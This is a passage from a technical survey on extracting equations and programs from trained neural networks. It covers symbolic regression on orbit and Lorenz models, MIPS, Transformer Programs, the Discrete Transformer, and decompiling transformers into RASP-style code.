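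On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the network had a lower mean squared error (8.2) than the formulas, which had 15.7 before the researchers fine-tuned the linear layers around them and 12.7 after. All three errors are tiny compared with the data's variance of about 8,600. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas had a much lower error than the network, both before and after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory by learning a patchwork of rules that doesn't generalize.

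The formulas still differ from the Lorenz equations. Some difference is unavoidable, because the network may use any linear mixture of the three original quantities as its coordinates. But in any such coordinates the Lorenz equations contain products of at most two variables, and two of the three recovered formulas contain products of three, so the formulas must be approximations. They probably generalize better because short polynomials can't fit the quirks of one trajectory as closely as a network with thousands of weights. Restricting PySR to the three operations in the Lorenz equations must also have helped, and a researcher who didn't know the answer might have allowed others. Like the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from DNA networks, the formulas work better as a replacement for the network than as an explanation of it.

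### Five laws of gravity from one transformer

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would learn Newton's law of gravitation even though, unlike a graph network, it doesn't have pairwise forces built into its design. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions of the next positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

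They then fine-tuned the transformer to output the strength of the force on a planet, and used PySR to relate its outputs to the two masses and the distance. The correct force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They repeated the regression on five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None was close to the correct law. When they trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR found the correct law in every sample, so neither the search nor the choice of samples explains the failure.

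Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But the formulas don't have to be taken literally. Three of the five don't include distance, and cos(cos(2.19m₁)) can only vary between 0.54 and 1. PySR returns its best formula however bad the fit, so the results may only mean that no short formula in these variables describes the transformer's answers. Either way, the transformer made excellent predictions of orbits without a usable version of Newton's law.

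The experiment also differs from the work on graph networks in what it measures. The transformer did not output forces until the researchers fine-tuned it, so the formulas describe how it adapts to a new task rather than a component it used to predict orbits. The transformer could in principle have computed something like a force internally that fine-tuning did not use.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) applied linear probes to the transformer of Vafa and colleagues. A linear probe searches for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. Even a planet's position was hard to recover, with an R² of about 0.86. The researchers attribute this to how the transformer represents space. It divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and starts each bin with its own random code, so neighbouring bins begin training with nothing in common.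 A circular orbit then appears as a blurred cloud of points, which is too imprecise for computing accurate distances.

Liu and colleagues changed three things, using a simpler simulation with one planet and one time interval:

- **Continuous positions.** The transformer reads and predicts coordinates as plain numbers, so nearby points have similar inputs. Using fewer bins also helps.
- **Noise in training.** Small errors in predicted coordinates accumulate until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding moderate noise to past positions during training teaches the network to correct such errors.
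- **A short memory.** The transformer sees only the last two positions. In Newtonian mechanics these are enough to determine the next one if the time step is small.

The first two changes improved the predictions, but the third determined what the network represented. When the network was given the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with only about 0.9. When it was given two, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues describe the 100-position network as Keplerian, because it fits a curve to the whole path, and the two-position network as Newtonian. The Keplerian network forecast orbits more accurately, so someone who cared only about prediction would have no reason to choose the one that represents the force.

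Probing gives weaker evidence than recovering a formula. A probe can show that a quantity is present in a network without showing that the network uses it, and the researchers have to know which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest adding symbolic regression to search for laws automatically. Lemos and colleagues (2023), cited by Vafa and colleagues, have already used this approach to recover the law of gravitation from a graph network trained on orbits, with Newton's laws of motion built into the network.

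### Whether a formula describes the network or the data

PySR fits equations only to the numbers that researchers record from a component, so a close fit is evidence about how that component behaves on similar inputs. Showing that the formula is also true of the world requires a separate test. In the force experiments, researchers could compare the formula with the law that generated the simulations, but they can't do this when the law is unknown.

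The usual substitute is to test the formula on data from other sources. Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, trained a graph network on data from one simulation program to estimate the fraction of the universe's energy density that is matter from the positions and speeds of dark matter halos. They then fitted formulas to each part of the network. On simulations from all six programs they tried, the formulas were about as accurate as the network, which had an error of around 6%. After they adjusted one constant, the formulas also worked for galaxies in simulations from five further programs, which model gas and star formation in different ways.

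A formula that captured only the quirks of one program would probably have failed these tests. Shao and colleagues speculate that this formula may reflect a fundamental physical relation. But the tests all used simulated universes, so the formula could instead reflect an assumption that the programs share.

Some researchers use the network only as a tool for finding the equation. Ibata and colleagues train a network on the data and use its derivatives to break the problem up, so the network's components don't need to match parts of the equation. For example, if a function is a sum g(x) + h(y), changing y doesn't affect how steeply the function rises with x, so its mixed second derivative in x and y is zero everywhere. Similar tests detect products and useful combinations of variables. For the formula μ√(a² + b² + c²), the method first separates μ from the rest, then finds that a, b and c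 affect the result only through a² + b² + c². Two functions remain, each of one variable, and these are easy to identify.

Ibata and colleagues found that the tests become unreliable when second derivatives are off by around 10%, so they designed a network to avoid this. In 2026 they reported that their method recovered all 120 equations in a standard physics benchmark from noise-free data.

### Networks made of formulas

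Another way to avoid a mismatch between network and formula is to build the network from formulas. In *MorphingNet*, Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) trace this idea to EQL, a 2016 design whose units compute elementary functions such as sines and products. A penalty during training pushes most weights to zero, and the remaining connections can be written out as an equation. But the designer has to choose the functions in advance and may not know which ones the problem needs.

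Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn a function for each connection, in the form of an adjustable curve made of short polynomial pieces. The exact formula for such a network has hundreds of constants, so users usually replace each curve with a familiar function that resembles it. Gao and colleagues point out that the resulting formula is less accurate than the network.

Gao and colleagues' own network has units that can change smoothly from one familiar function into another. One type of unit becomes an exponential, a sine wave, a power or a logarithm depending on the values of a few constants, which gradient-based training adjusts along with the weights. The trained network is an exact formula, but usually a long one. One with 50 inputs had 48 operations and 519 constants. A further step searches for shorter expressions that keep the error within a fixed limit, and reduced this formula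 to 0.796 · e^(z₂) · sin(z₁), where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of five of the inputs. They report that the method recovered the original formula for 96 of 104 test problems, all of which used functions that the shortening step had available.

On a million data points, Gao and colleagues' method took about five minutes on a graphics processor, while a fast evolutionary program took a median of 11.8 hours. This speed could also help with extraction, since a component of a trained network can supply any number of recorded inputs and outputs. However, their tests start from data rather than a trained network.

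## Generating code from networks with discrete internal states

The DFAs extracted in the bracket experiments could not express the general rule, which needs a program with an integer variable for the count. To recover such a program from a recurrent network, an extraction method has to identify which integers or bits the hidden state represents.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this in a method called MIPS. The user supplies examples of a task, and MIPS trains a recurrent network on them and prints a Python program. The network has two parts:

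hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here h is the hidden state, x the input and y the output at step t, and f and g are small feedforward networks. MIPS is designed to replace f and g with formulas and put these in a loop.

### Finding a small network and tidying its weights

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that solves the task. Five numbers determine a network's size: the number of values in the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million combinations, giving most importance to depth. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting weights. It moves up the ranking until a network gets every example in a test batch of 65,536 right, then searches back down for a smaller network that also gets them all right.

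The resulting network sizes often make sense for the task. For example, to output the number from k steps earlier, a network has to store the current number and the k before it, and the smallest network MIPS found had k + 1 hidden values.

The weights still look random at this point. Suppose one network stores the last two inputs as (p, q). Another can store (p + q, p − q) and produce the same outputs, as long as its other weights undo the mixing. Infinitely many mixtures work equally well, and training settles on an arbitrary one. MIPS therefore converts the weights to a standard form in five steps:

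1. Rescale the hidden state so that it varies equally in every direction. This makes the next step numerically stable.
2. Choose new coordinates in which the hidden values affect each other as little as possible. Mathematicians call the result Jordan normal form.
3. Use the remaining freedom in the coordinates to simplify how the input enters the hidden state.
4. Remove constants that have no effect on later states, and adjust g to compensate.
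5. Round any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

Michaud and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that adds up its last five inputs. Without these steps, the program has five variables that start at values such as 198 and 483, and one of its lines sets b to b − c − d − e + x + 480. With them, the program passes each input through five variables in turn and outputs a + b + c + d + e.

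### Bits and integers in the hidden state

MIPS next runs the training examples through the network and records the hidden states. On many tasks the hidden states form tight clusters, and MIPS looks for two patterns among the clusters.

In the first pattern, the clusters represent bits. It takes 2ᵇ clusters to represent b bits, so the four clusters in the network that adds binary numbers represent two bits, the output digit and the carry. The positions of the clusters don't always show which bit values each one represents, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters have 24 possible assignments and eight have 40,320, but sixteen have about 20 trillion, so this approach is practical only for a few bits.

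In the second pattern, the clusters represent integers and lie on an evenly spaced lattice. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with recorded values of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all three exactly is 1.5, so this is the spacing of the lattice:

- 1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2
- 3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2
- 6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2
- 7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

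The four states therefore represent 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 would correspond to 4.7, which never occurred in the recorded data. The labels could also be 0, 1, 3 and 4, with an offset of 1.7, because only the spacing is determined. This arbitrary choice of offset explains some odd constants in the generated code. For example, the program for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each input from it, and outputs 884 minus the variable.

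Hidden states in real networks are slightly noisy, which would ruin this calculation. If the second value were 3.21, the gaps would be 1.51, 2.99 and 1.50, and their largest exact common divisor would be 0.01. The four states would then get labels such as 170 and 321. MIPS avoids this by treating remainders below a cutoff as zero. It tries many cutoffs and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, where the length depends on the size of the integers and the remaining errors. When the hidden state has several dimensions, MIPS applies the same idea to the volumes of lattice cells. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), reports that changing the threshold for accepting a lattice from 0.01 to 0.1 did not change the results.

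### From tables to a Python program

Once every hidden state has a label, f becomes a lookup table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and g becomes one that gives the output for each state. MIPS then searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

For bits, the method can always write a formula by listing the input combinations that give "true" and joining them with "or". If only the number of true bits matters, it also tries a formula based on their sum and keeps the shorter of the two. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, then searches through all expressions of up to six symbols. If nothing fits, it inserts a placeholder, and the program runs but gives wrong answers.

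This is the program MIPS generated for adding two binary numbers, with descriptive names in place of its single-letter variables:

```python
def add(first, second):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for i in range(10):
        p, q = first[i], second[i]
        new_digit = carry ^ p ^ q
        new_carry = carry + p + q > 1
        digit, carry = new_digit, new_carry
        result.append(digit)
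    return result
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", so the new digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The lists start with the lowest digit. To add 3 and 1, the program reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first two steps each give the digit 0 and a carry, and the third gives 1, so the result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder. The training examples contained only inputs and sums, so the network had to learn the carry on its own.

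Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers correctly. The proof applies only to the program. The evidence that the network computes the same function comes from testing it on examples.

Other programs are correct but longer than necessary. For bitwise AND, MIPS produced a formula with six alternatives of four conditions each, when "p and q" would be enough. MIPS fits each state variable separately, so it reproduces details of the network's hidden state that have no effect on the output.

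### Results on 62 tasks

In 2024, MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark by producing programs that were 100% accurate. The solved tasks include bitwise logic, sums of recent numbers, parity and simple simulations of motion. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. Both systems solved 19, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

The comparison dates from January 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current language models. GPT-4 Turbo also had much less information to work from. It was given one short example of inputs and outputs and three attempts, while the networks were trained on batches of 4,096 examples for at least 10,000 steps. Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether MIPS could solve any tasks that a language model couldn't. They don't claim that it is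 better at programming in general, since language models can write code for much harder problems.

They also removed every task on which training failed to produce a perfect network, so the 52% success rate measures how often a program was extracted from a network that had already solved its task. The rate for new problems would be lower, because some networks would fail to learn them.

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures:

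- Noise or strong non-linearity distorts the lattice, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. This happened for the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. A person could still recognize the rule from the table, but the formula search rejects any formula that disagrees with an entry.
- The network stores information in a quantity that varies continuously, so there are no clusters to label. This happened when the task was to say which digit had occurred most often so far.

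MIPS failed on some tasks close to ones it solved. It extracted an adder for binary numbers but not for bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It also failed to recover the bracket counter, although the smallest network for that task had only one hidden value.

### Transformer Programs

MIPS depends on training happening to produce discrete hidden states. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, instead restricted a transformer so that it always ends training as a program. They imposed three main constraints:

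- The residual stream consists of separate named variables, starting with the token and its position. Each component reads a few of them and writes its result to a new one, so nothing gets mixed together.
- Each attention head has a matching rule, which pairs every value of one variable with a single value of another. The head finds the nearest position that satisfies the rule and copies a variable from it. A second type of head counts the matching positions.
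- Each MLP layer works as a lookup table, usually with two variables as input.

A final classifier gives each possible answer a score by adding up numerical weights for the variables, and the highest score wins.

Gradient descent can't directly make a discrete choice, such as which variable a head should read, so during training each head reads a weighted mixture of all the available variables. Training gradually lowers a temperature setting, which concentrates the weight on one option. After training, the method keeps the most likely option for every choice and writes the network as a Python program. The program computes the same function as this discrete network by construction, so its fidelity to that network is 100%.

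In one small example, the network reads a string of letters and numbers that ends in a letter, and has to output the number that followed the same letter earlier. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The first head copies the previous token into a new variable at every position, so the position of the 1 now also stores an "a". From the final "a", the second head finds the position where the new variable is "a" and copies the token there, 1. The program made no errors on held-out test examples.

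In 2023, Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with sequences of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. Accuracy exceeded 99% on five tasks and was lowest, at 75.69%, for listing the tokens in order of frequency. They also used the method to find the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer of similar size.

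Longer sequences and larger vocabularies made the tasks harder. Standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks where training failed to find one.

The programs also differed from what a person would write. A handwritten sorting program needs two layers with one attention head each, while the best learned network had three layers with eight heads each. A smaller network that sorted with over 99% accuracy became about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights. One of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the first places of the output and to a 4 when filling later ones. Such rules of thumb often work on short lists of small numbers, but they are not a sorting algorithm.

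### What an audit of the programs found

Most of the 2023 scores count each output token separately, so a partly wrong answer earns partial credit. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 new Transformer Programs on nine tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was right. These are results from October 2026 for the best program on six of the tasks:

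| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each symbol occurs | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Checking two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

The counting program had a perfect score, but an automatic prover found that it fails on seven copies of the symbol 4, answering "six" at every position. A random test could easily miss this, because only about one in 47,000 random seven-symbol inputs repeats a single symbol throughout. The code made the cause clear. The program counts seven correctly, but its classifier can only answer with numbers from one to six, because none of its training examples had an answer of seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five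 networks, all five answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

The frequency-ranking programs were much harder to understand. Each has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and although individual lines can be easy to read, the answer depends on dozens of numerical weights. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program gives 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to a component that correctly counts four 4s. The classifier multiplies this count by its weights, which takes 8.6 points off the score for 3 and only 1.4 off the score for 4. Without that component, 3 would have won by a tenth of a point. This explains one wrong answer, but Lee and colleagues could not work out the program's overall ranking method.

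Making the choices discrete can also greatly reduce accuracy. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one network got 90.50% of additions right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.16% right. Further training towards discrete choices raised the final score to 56.12%. The 100% fidelity of a Transformer Program applies only to the discrete network, which can be much less accurate than the network was when its choices were still mixtures.

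Better training examples, a larger network and a different training schedule together raised the best score for addition from 2.73% to 76.30%. In 2025, Lai-Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive Transformer Programs, a set of changes intended to narrow the gap with standard transformers. When Lee and colleagues implemented these changes for frequency ranking, the average share of correct tokens fell from 82% to 65%.

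### The Discrete Transformer

Transformer Programs mostly handle categories and counts, so their code is largely matching rules and lookup tables. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) wanted to extract arithmetic. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream at each position is a list of ordinary numbers. Each component appends one number to the list and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

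The components have separate jobs. An attention head copies a number from one position to another. A sub-MLP, which is a very small feedforward network, reads two numbers from its own position and computes a third. The output is a weighted sum of everything on the list. As in Transformer Programs, a falling temperature turns each component's mixture of possible inputs into a definite choice. Extraction then has three stages:

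1. Test each attention head against two hypotheses. One is that it always copies from a fixed number of steps back, and the other is that it copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. The test compares each hypothesis with the positions the head attends to on validation data.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each sub-MLP and fit a formula with PySR.
3. Start from the output and drop any number with a very small weight. Replace each remaining number with the formula or copying rule that produced it, and continue backwards until only the original inputs are left.

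The parity of the last two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the current bit x and the previous one p. One head copies p, and PySR finds this formula for a sub-MLP:

v = 3.57(p − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

After combining two heads that both copy p, the output is

y = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17p

Neither line looks like parity. But substituting the first into the second and multiplying out gives approximately

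y = x + p − 2xp

This is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Zhang and colleagues use a standard algebra package for this step.

Some heads match neither hypothesis. In the cases Zhang and colleagues examined, this mismatch didn't matter because the final program didn't use those heads' outputs. Other tasks need more hypotheses. For looking up a value by its key, for example, they added a third hypothesis, in which a head copies from a position with an equal key.

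Limiting each sub-MLP to two inputs keeps PySR's search small, but it also restricts what a small network can compute. A two-layer network failed to learn the parity of three bits with this limit, but succeeded when allowed three inputs per sub-MLP.

### Results against MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 2026 on 29 tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. They took the MIPS scores from the earlier work and counted an output as correct if it rounded to the right integer:

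| Type of task | Tasks | Solved perfectly by MIPS | Solved perfectly by the Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-linear rules | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | not applicable | average error below 0.01 on all five |

The Discrete Transformer solved none of the three integer tasks that MIPS had failed, though it reached 98% accuracy on one of them, balanced brackets. It also failed one task that MIPS had solved, binary addition, where it reached 99%. Its main advance is on tasks such as computing a moving average or the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle because it needs discrete states.

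Zhang and colleagues' comparison leaves out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operations can't express, and it includes only three of the 30 tasks that MIPS failed. Two of the successes credited to MIPS, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, don't appear in the list that Michaud and colleagues published.

Some tasks were also easier for the Discrete Transformer. To compute a running total, a MIPS network has to keep the total in its hidden state. The Discrete Transformer receives its earlier outputs as part of its input, so it only has to add the next number to the last total. Its program adds the current value to the one nine places back, which is the next number when the input list has ten items but the wrong number when it has twenty. The MIPS program for the same task works for any length once someone changes the loop limit.

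### Explaining a network built for extraction

All three methods produce a program by training a new network. Friedman and colleagues say they want to design a more interpretable transformer, not to extract rules from an existing one. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction *using* neural networks. This approach suits someone who has examples of a task and wants readable code. But someone who wants to know what an existing network does would have to train a second network on the same task, and that network might solve it differently.

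Zhang and colleagues' own experiments show how easily this can happen. When they removed the sub-MLPs from a network that computes the maximum of two numbers, it stopped using arithmetic and learned an attention head that copies the larger one. They also changed the method for simulating a spring, where the network normally learns

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

They hid the two most recent outputs from the network, and it learned another rule:

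yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first rule into itself gives the second, so both produce the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to steer the network towards a preferred kind of program. Because different programs can produce the same outputs, a correct program for a task is weak evidence about how any other network performs it.

A researcher could train the restricted network to imitate an existing one, mistakes included. The program would then describe the existing network's behaviour to the extent that the imitation succeeded. But the program's variables and steps would be those of the imitating network. Adriaensen and Maene objected to extracting an automaton in this way for the same reason.

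A restricted design doesn't guarantee a short program either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with four layers, each with four heads and four sub-MLPs, to add the last two numbers. The program generated from it had 78 lines because many components did the same job. Adding a penalty on the output weights during training reduced the program to 22 lines, about as long as the one from a minimal network.

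In principle, the later steps of MIPS could recover a program from any recurrent network whose hidden states fall into clusters or onto a lattice, regardless of who trained it. Michaud and colleagues applied them only to networks chosen for being as small as possible, with at most 81 hidden values. They list much larger networks and transformers as future work.

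## Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a short program

Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer convert easily into code because their designers restricted them in advance. An ordinary transformer adds everything into one residual stream, attends to many positions at once and often spreads a computation over several heads. In 2026, Huang and colleagues nevertheless rewrote some small ordinary transformers as programs of a few lines.

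### The operations of RASP

Their target language is a dialect of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, three years after they extracted automata from recurrent networks. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input's tokens and their positions. It builds further sequences with three kinds of operation:

- **Select** compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "the second position comes just before the first".
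- **Aggregate** gives each position the average of some value over the positions that select marked for it.
- **Elementwise operations** compute something at each position separately, such as whether the token there is a vowel.

For the input o, b, r, o, a program can, for each position, select the previous position and aggregate its token. The second, third and fourth positions then store the preceding letters o, b and r. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to an attention head, and an elementwise operation corresponds to an MLP layer.

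Kwon and Rager write in *RASP* (2024) that one aim of the 2021 work was to put an upper limit on the number of heads and layers a task requires. People wrote the programs by hand, and trained transformers didn't always follow them. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that Weiss and colleagues compared the attention in their programs with that of trained transformers and found that the similarity varied, with only a partial match for reversing a string.

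RASP later became important for explaining length generalization, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a transformer generalizes this way when its task has a short RASP program. If they are right, the trained weights may contain such a program, and it should be possible to extract it.

### Earlier attempts to reverse the compiler

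The first attempts at extraction used transformers compiled from known programs with Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues. The forum post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* explains that training a model to describe transformers requires many pairs of a transformer and its description. These pairs are easy to produce by compiling descriptions into transformers, whereas writing descriptions for existing transformers is hard.

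*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) uses randomly generated programs. The generator starts with the tokens and positions, picks an operation, fills in its inputs from the available sequences, and adds the result to those sequences. In a second phase, it removes each sequence once an operation has used it, until a single output remains. Baker (2023) and Langosco et al. (2024) also worked on recovering programs from the weights of Tracr transformers.

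Compiled transformers are easier to rewrite as programs than trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes them as containing only the components the program needs, so there is nothing to prune. Their attention is "hard", so a head either selects a position or ignores it. Their variables lie in perpendicular directions, so one can read each variable without interference from the others. Above all, a short program certainly exists, because the weights came from one. Training guarantees none of these properties, and a decompiler trained only on compiled weights gets no examples of redundant heads or overlapping variables.

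### An exact translation

Huang and colleagues derive the program from the weights by algebra, rather than training a model to guess it. They write the program in a dialect of RASP they call D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"). A D-RASP selector holds a numerical score for each pair of positions instead of a yes or no. The aggregate operation adds up the selectors it receives and converts the summed scores into weights that sum to one, as an attention head does. The project operation converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

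The translation depends on one condition, which concerns layer normalization. This is a step that rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it:

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + β

The constants γ and β come from training. Subtracting the mean is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Dividing by the standard deviation is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on all the parts together. Huang and colleagues therefore require that replacing γ divided by the standard deviation with a constant has almost no effect on the network's outputs. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to meet this condition with little loss of performance.

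When the condition holds, one can trace every contribution to the residual stream separately. Before the first layer, the stream at position i is Etᵢ + Ppᵢ. Here tᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token, pᵢ marks the position in the same way, and E and P are the network's tables of codes for tokens and positions. A head scores position j from position i with two weight matrices, Q and K:

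score(i, j) = (Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etⱼ + Ppⱼ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and each becomes a selector:

| Selector | Matrix | What a large entry means |
|---|---|---|
| Token to token | EᵀQᵀKE | This token attends to that token, wherever it is |
| Token to position | EᵀQᵀKP | This token attends to that position, whatever is there |
| Position to token | PᵀQᵀKE | This position attends to that token |
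| Position to position | PᵀQᵀKP | This position attends to that position |

The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens and positions, so people can read them. One network's residual stream has 256 dimensions with no obvious meaning, but its token-to-token matrix has one row and one column for each of 26 letters and a few markers. The head outputs two new variables, a weighted average of the tokens and a weighted average of the positions. The same procedure applies to later layers, which receive more variables.

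The resulting program is exact but can be very long, because every route through the network gets its own variable. In a network with four heads per layer, each head produces an averaged version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP into a separate operation for each input, as the method later tries to do, doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Every head also needs a selector for each pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone requires 4 × 2,000² = 16 million selectors. The four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines. A one-layer program has 56: 16 selectors, 8 aggregates, 10 MLP operations, 20 projections, a constant and the final prediction.

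### Pruning and naming

The second step looks for a small part of this program that behaves like the whole. To remove a connection, the method replaces what it carries with a constant, trained to change the outputs as little as possible. The constant is the same for every input and position, so the connection no longer carries any information. This is a causal test because it measures how the network's output changes when a connection is removed.

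Testing millions of lines one by one would take too long. Huang and colleagues instead give each connection an adjustable gate and train all the gates together to minimize

(difference between the pruned and original outputs) + λ × (expected number of connections kept)

A larger λ produces a shorter and usually less faithful program. They also avoid writing out the full program by pruning it in three stages, from coarse to fine:

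1. **Components.** Remove connections between whole heads and MLPs. Each removal deletes every variable whose route uses that connection. This stage also replaces layer normalization with its linear version.
2. **Routes.** Expand what is left into separate variables and remove the unnecessary ones. Try to split each MLP into a sum of smaller ones with one input each, because a function of one variable is easier to understand.
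3. **Selectors.** Expand each remaining attention score into its separate terms, like the four above, and remove those that make no difference.

The method then tries to replace the remaining components with functions and patterns from a small library. For MLPs, the library contains functions such as leaving the input unchanged or setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. For selectors and projections, it contains patterns such as "same token", "previous position" and "every third position". The method accepts a replacement only if enough of the network's predictions stay the same. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, the method pushes the matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers. If nothing fits an MLP, a person has to interpret it from sample inputs and outputs.

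Match accuracy measures fidelity as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same prediction at every scored position. In a task that requires copying 100 tokens, a single disagreement makes the whole input a mismatch. In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues vary λ to trace the Pareto front between match accuracy and program length, and take the shortest program that reaches 0.9. That program may still differ from the network on up to one input in ten. Their project page lets readers compare the longer and shorter programs for each network.

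### Finding the most frequent letter

One of the tasks is to read a string of letters and output the most common one. Huang and colleagues trained one network with a single layer and another with four, each with four heads per layer. These are the networks whose full translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, shown here with descriptive names:

```
shares     = aggregate(token)               # no selector, so a plain average
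scores     = project(shares, same token)    # markers score zero
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The network receives "obro" with a start marker before it and a separator after it. At the separator, the average covers all six tokens, so o has a share of 2/6 and b and r have 1/6 each. The second line multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000, which gives o a score of 3,333 and b and r 1,667 each. The third line turns these scores into probabilities, and o gets practically all of the probability. The markers have to score zero because in a one-letter string the letter is no more common than the start marker or the separator.

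The final programs matched their networks on 99% and 100% of inputs. The four-layer network is much larger, but its extra layers contribute almost nothing to its predictions.

### Copying a string

In another task, the network reads a list of different numbers and has to write it out again. The network has two layers with one head each, and the program uses both heads but neither MLP. In simplified notation, it reads:

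```
1  s1         = select(position, position, key is one before query)
2  previous   = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2         = select(token, previous, key equals query)
4  next       = aggregate(s2, token)
5  scores     = project(next, same token)
6  constant   = a small score for the end marker
7  prediction = softmax(scores + constant)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has already copied the first two numbers. Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at every position:

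| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| Previous token | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The network must continue from position 7, where the token is 23. Line 3 finds position 3, whose previous token is 23. Line 4 retrieves the token there, 6, and line 5 gives it the highest score. Special rules for the markers make the separator retrieve the first number, so that copying can start. After the final 9, the matching position holds the separator instead of a number, and the constant in line 6 gives the end marker the highest score.

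Olsson and colleagues described this mechanism, known as an induction head, in language models in 2022. Theorists had also proposed it as the RASP program for this task. Here an automatic method recovered it from the weights, and every operation has a name from the library. However, the published scores for the program are slightly inconsistent. The program copies 100% of test strings correctly and the network at least 99%, so their outputs should match on almost all strings, but the reported match accuracy is 94%.

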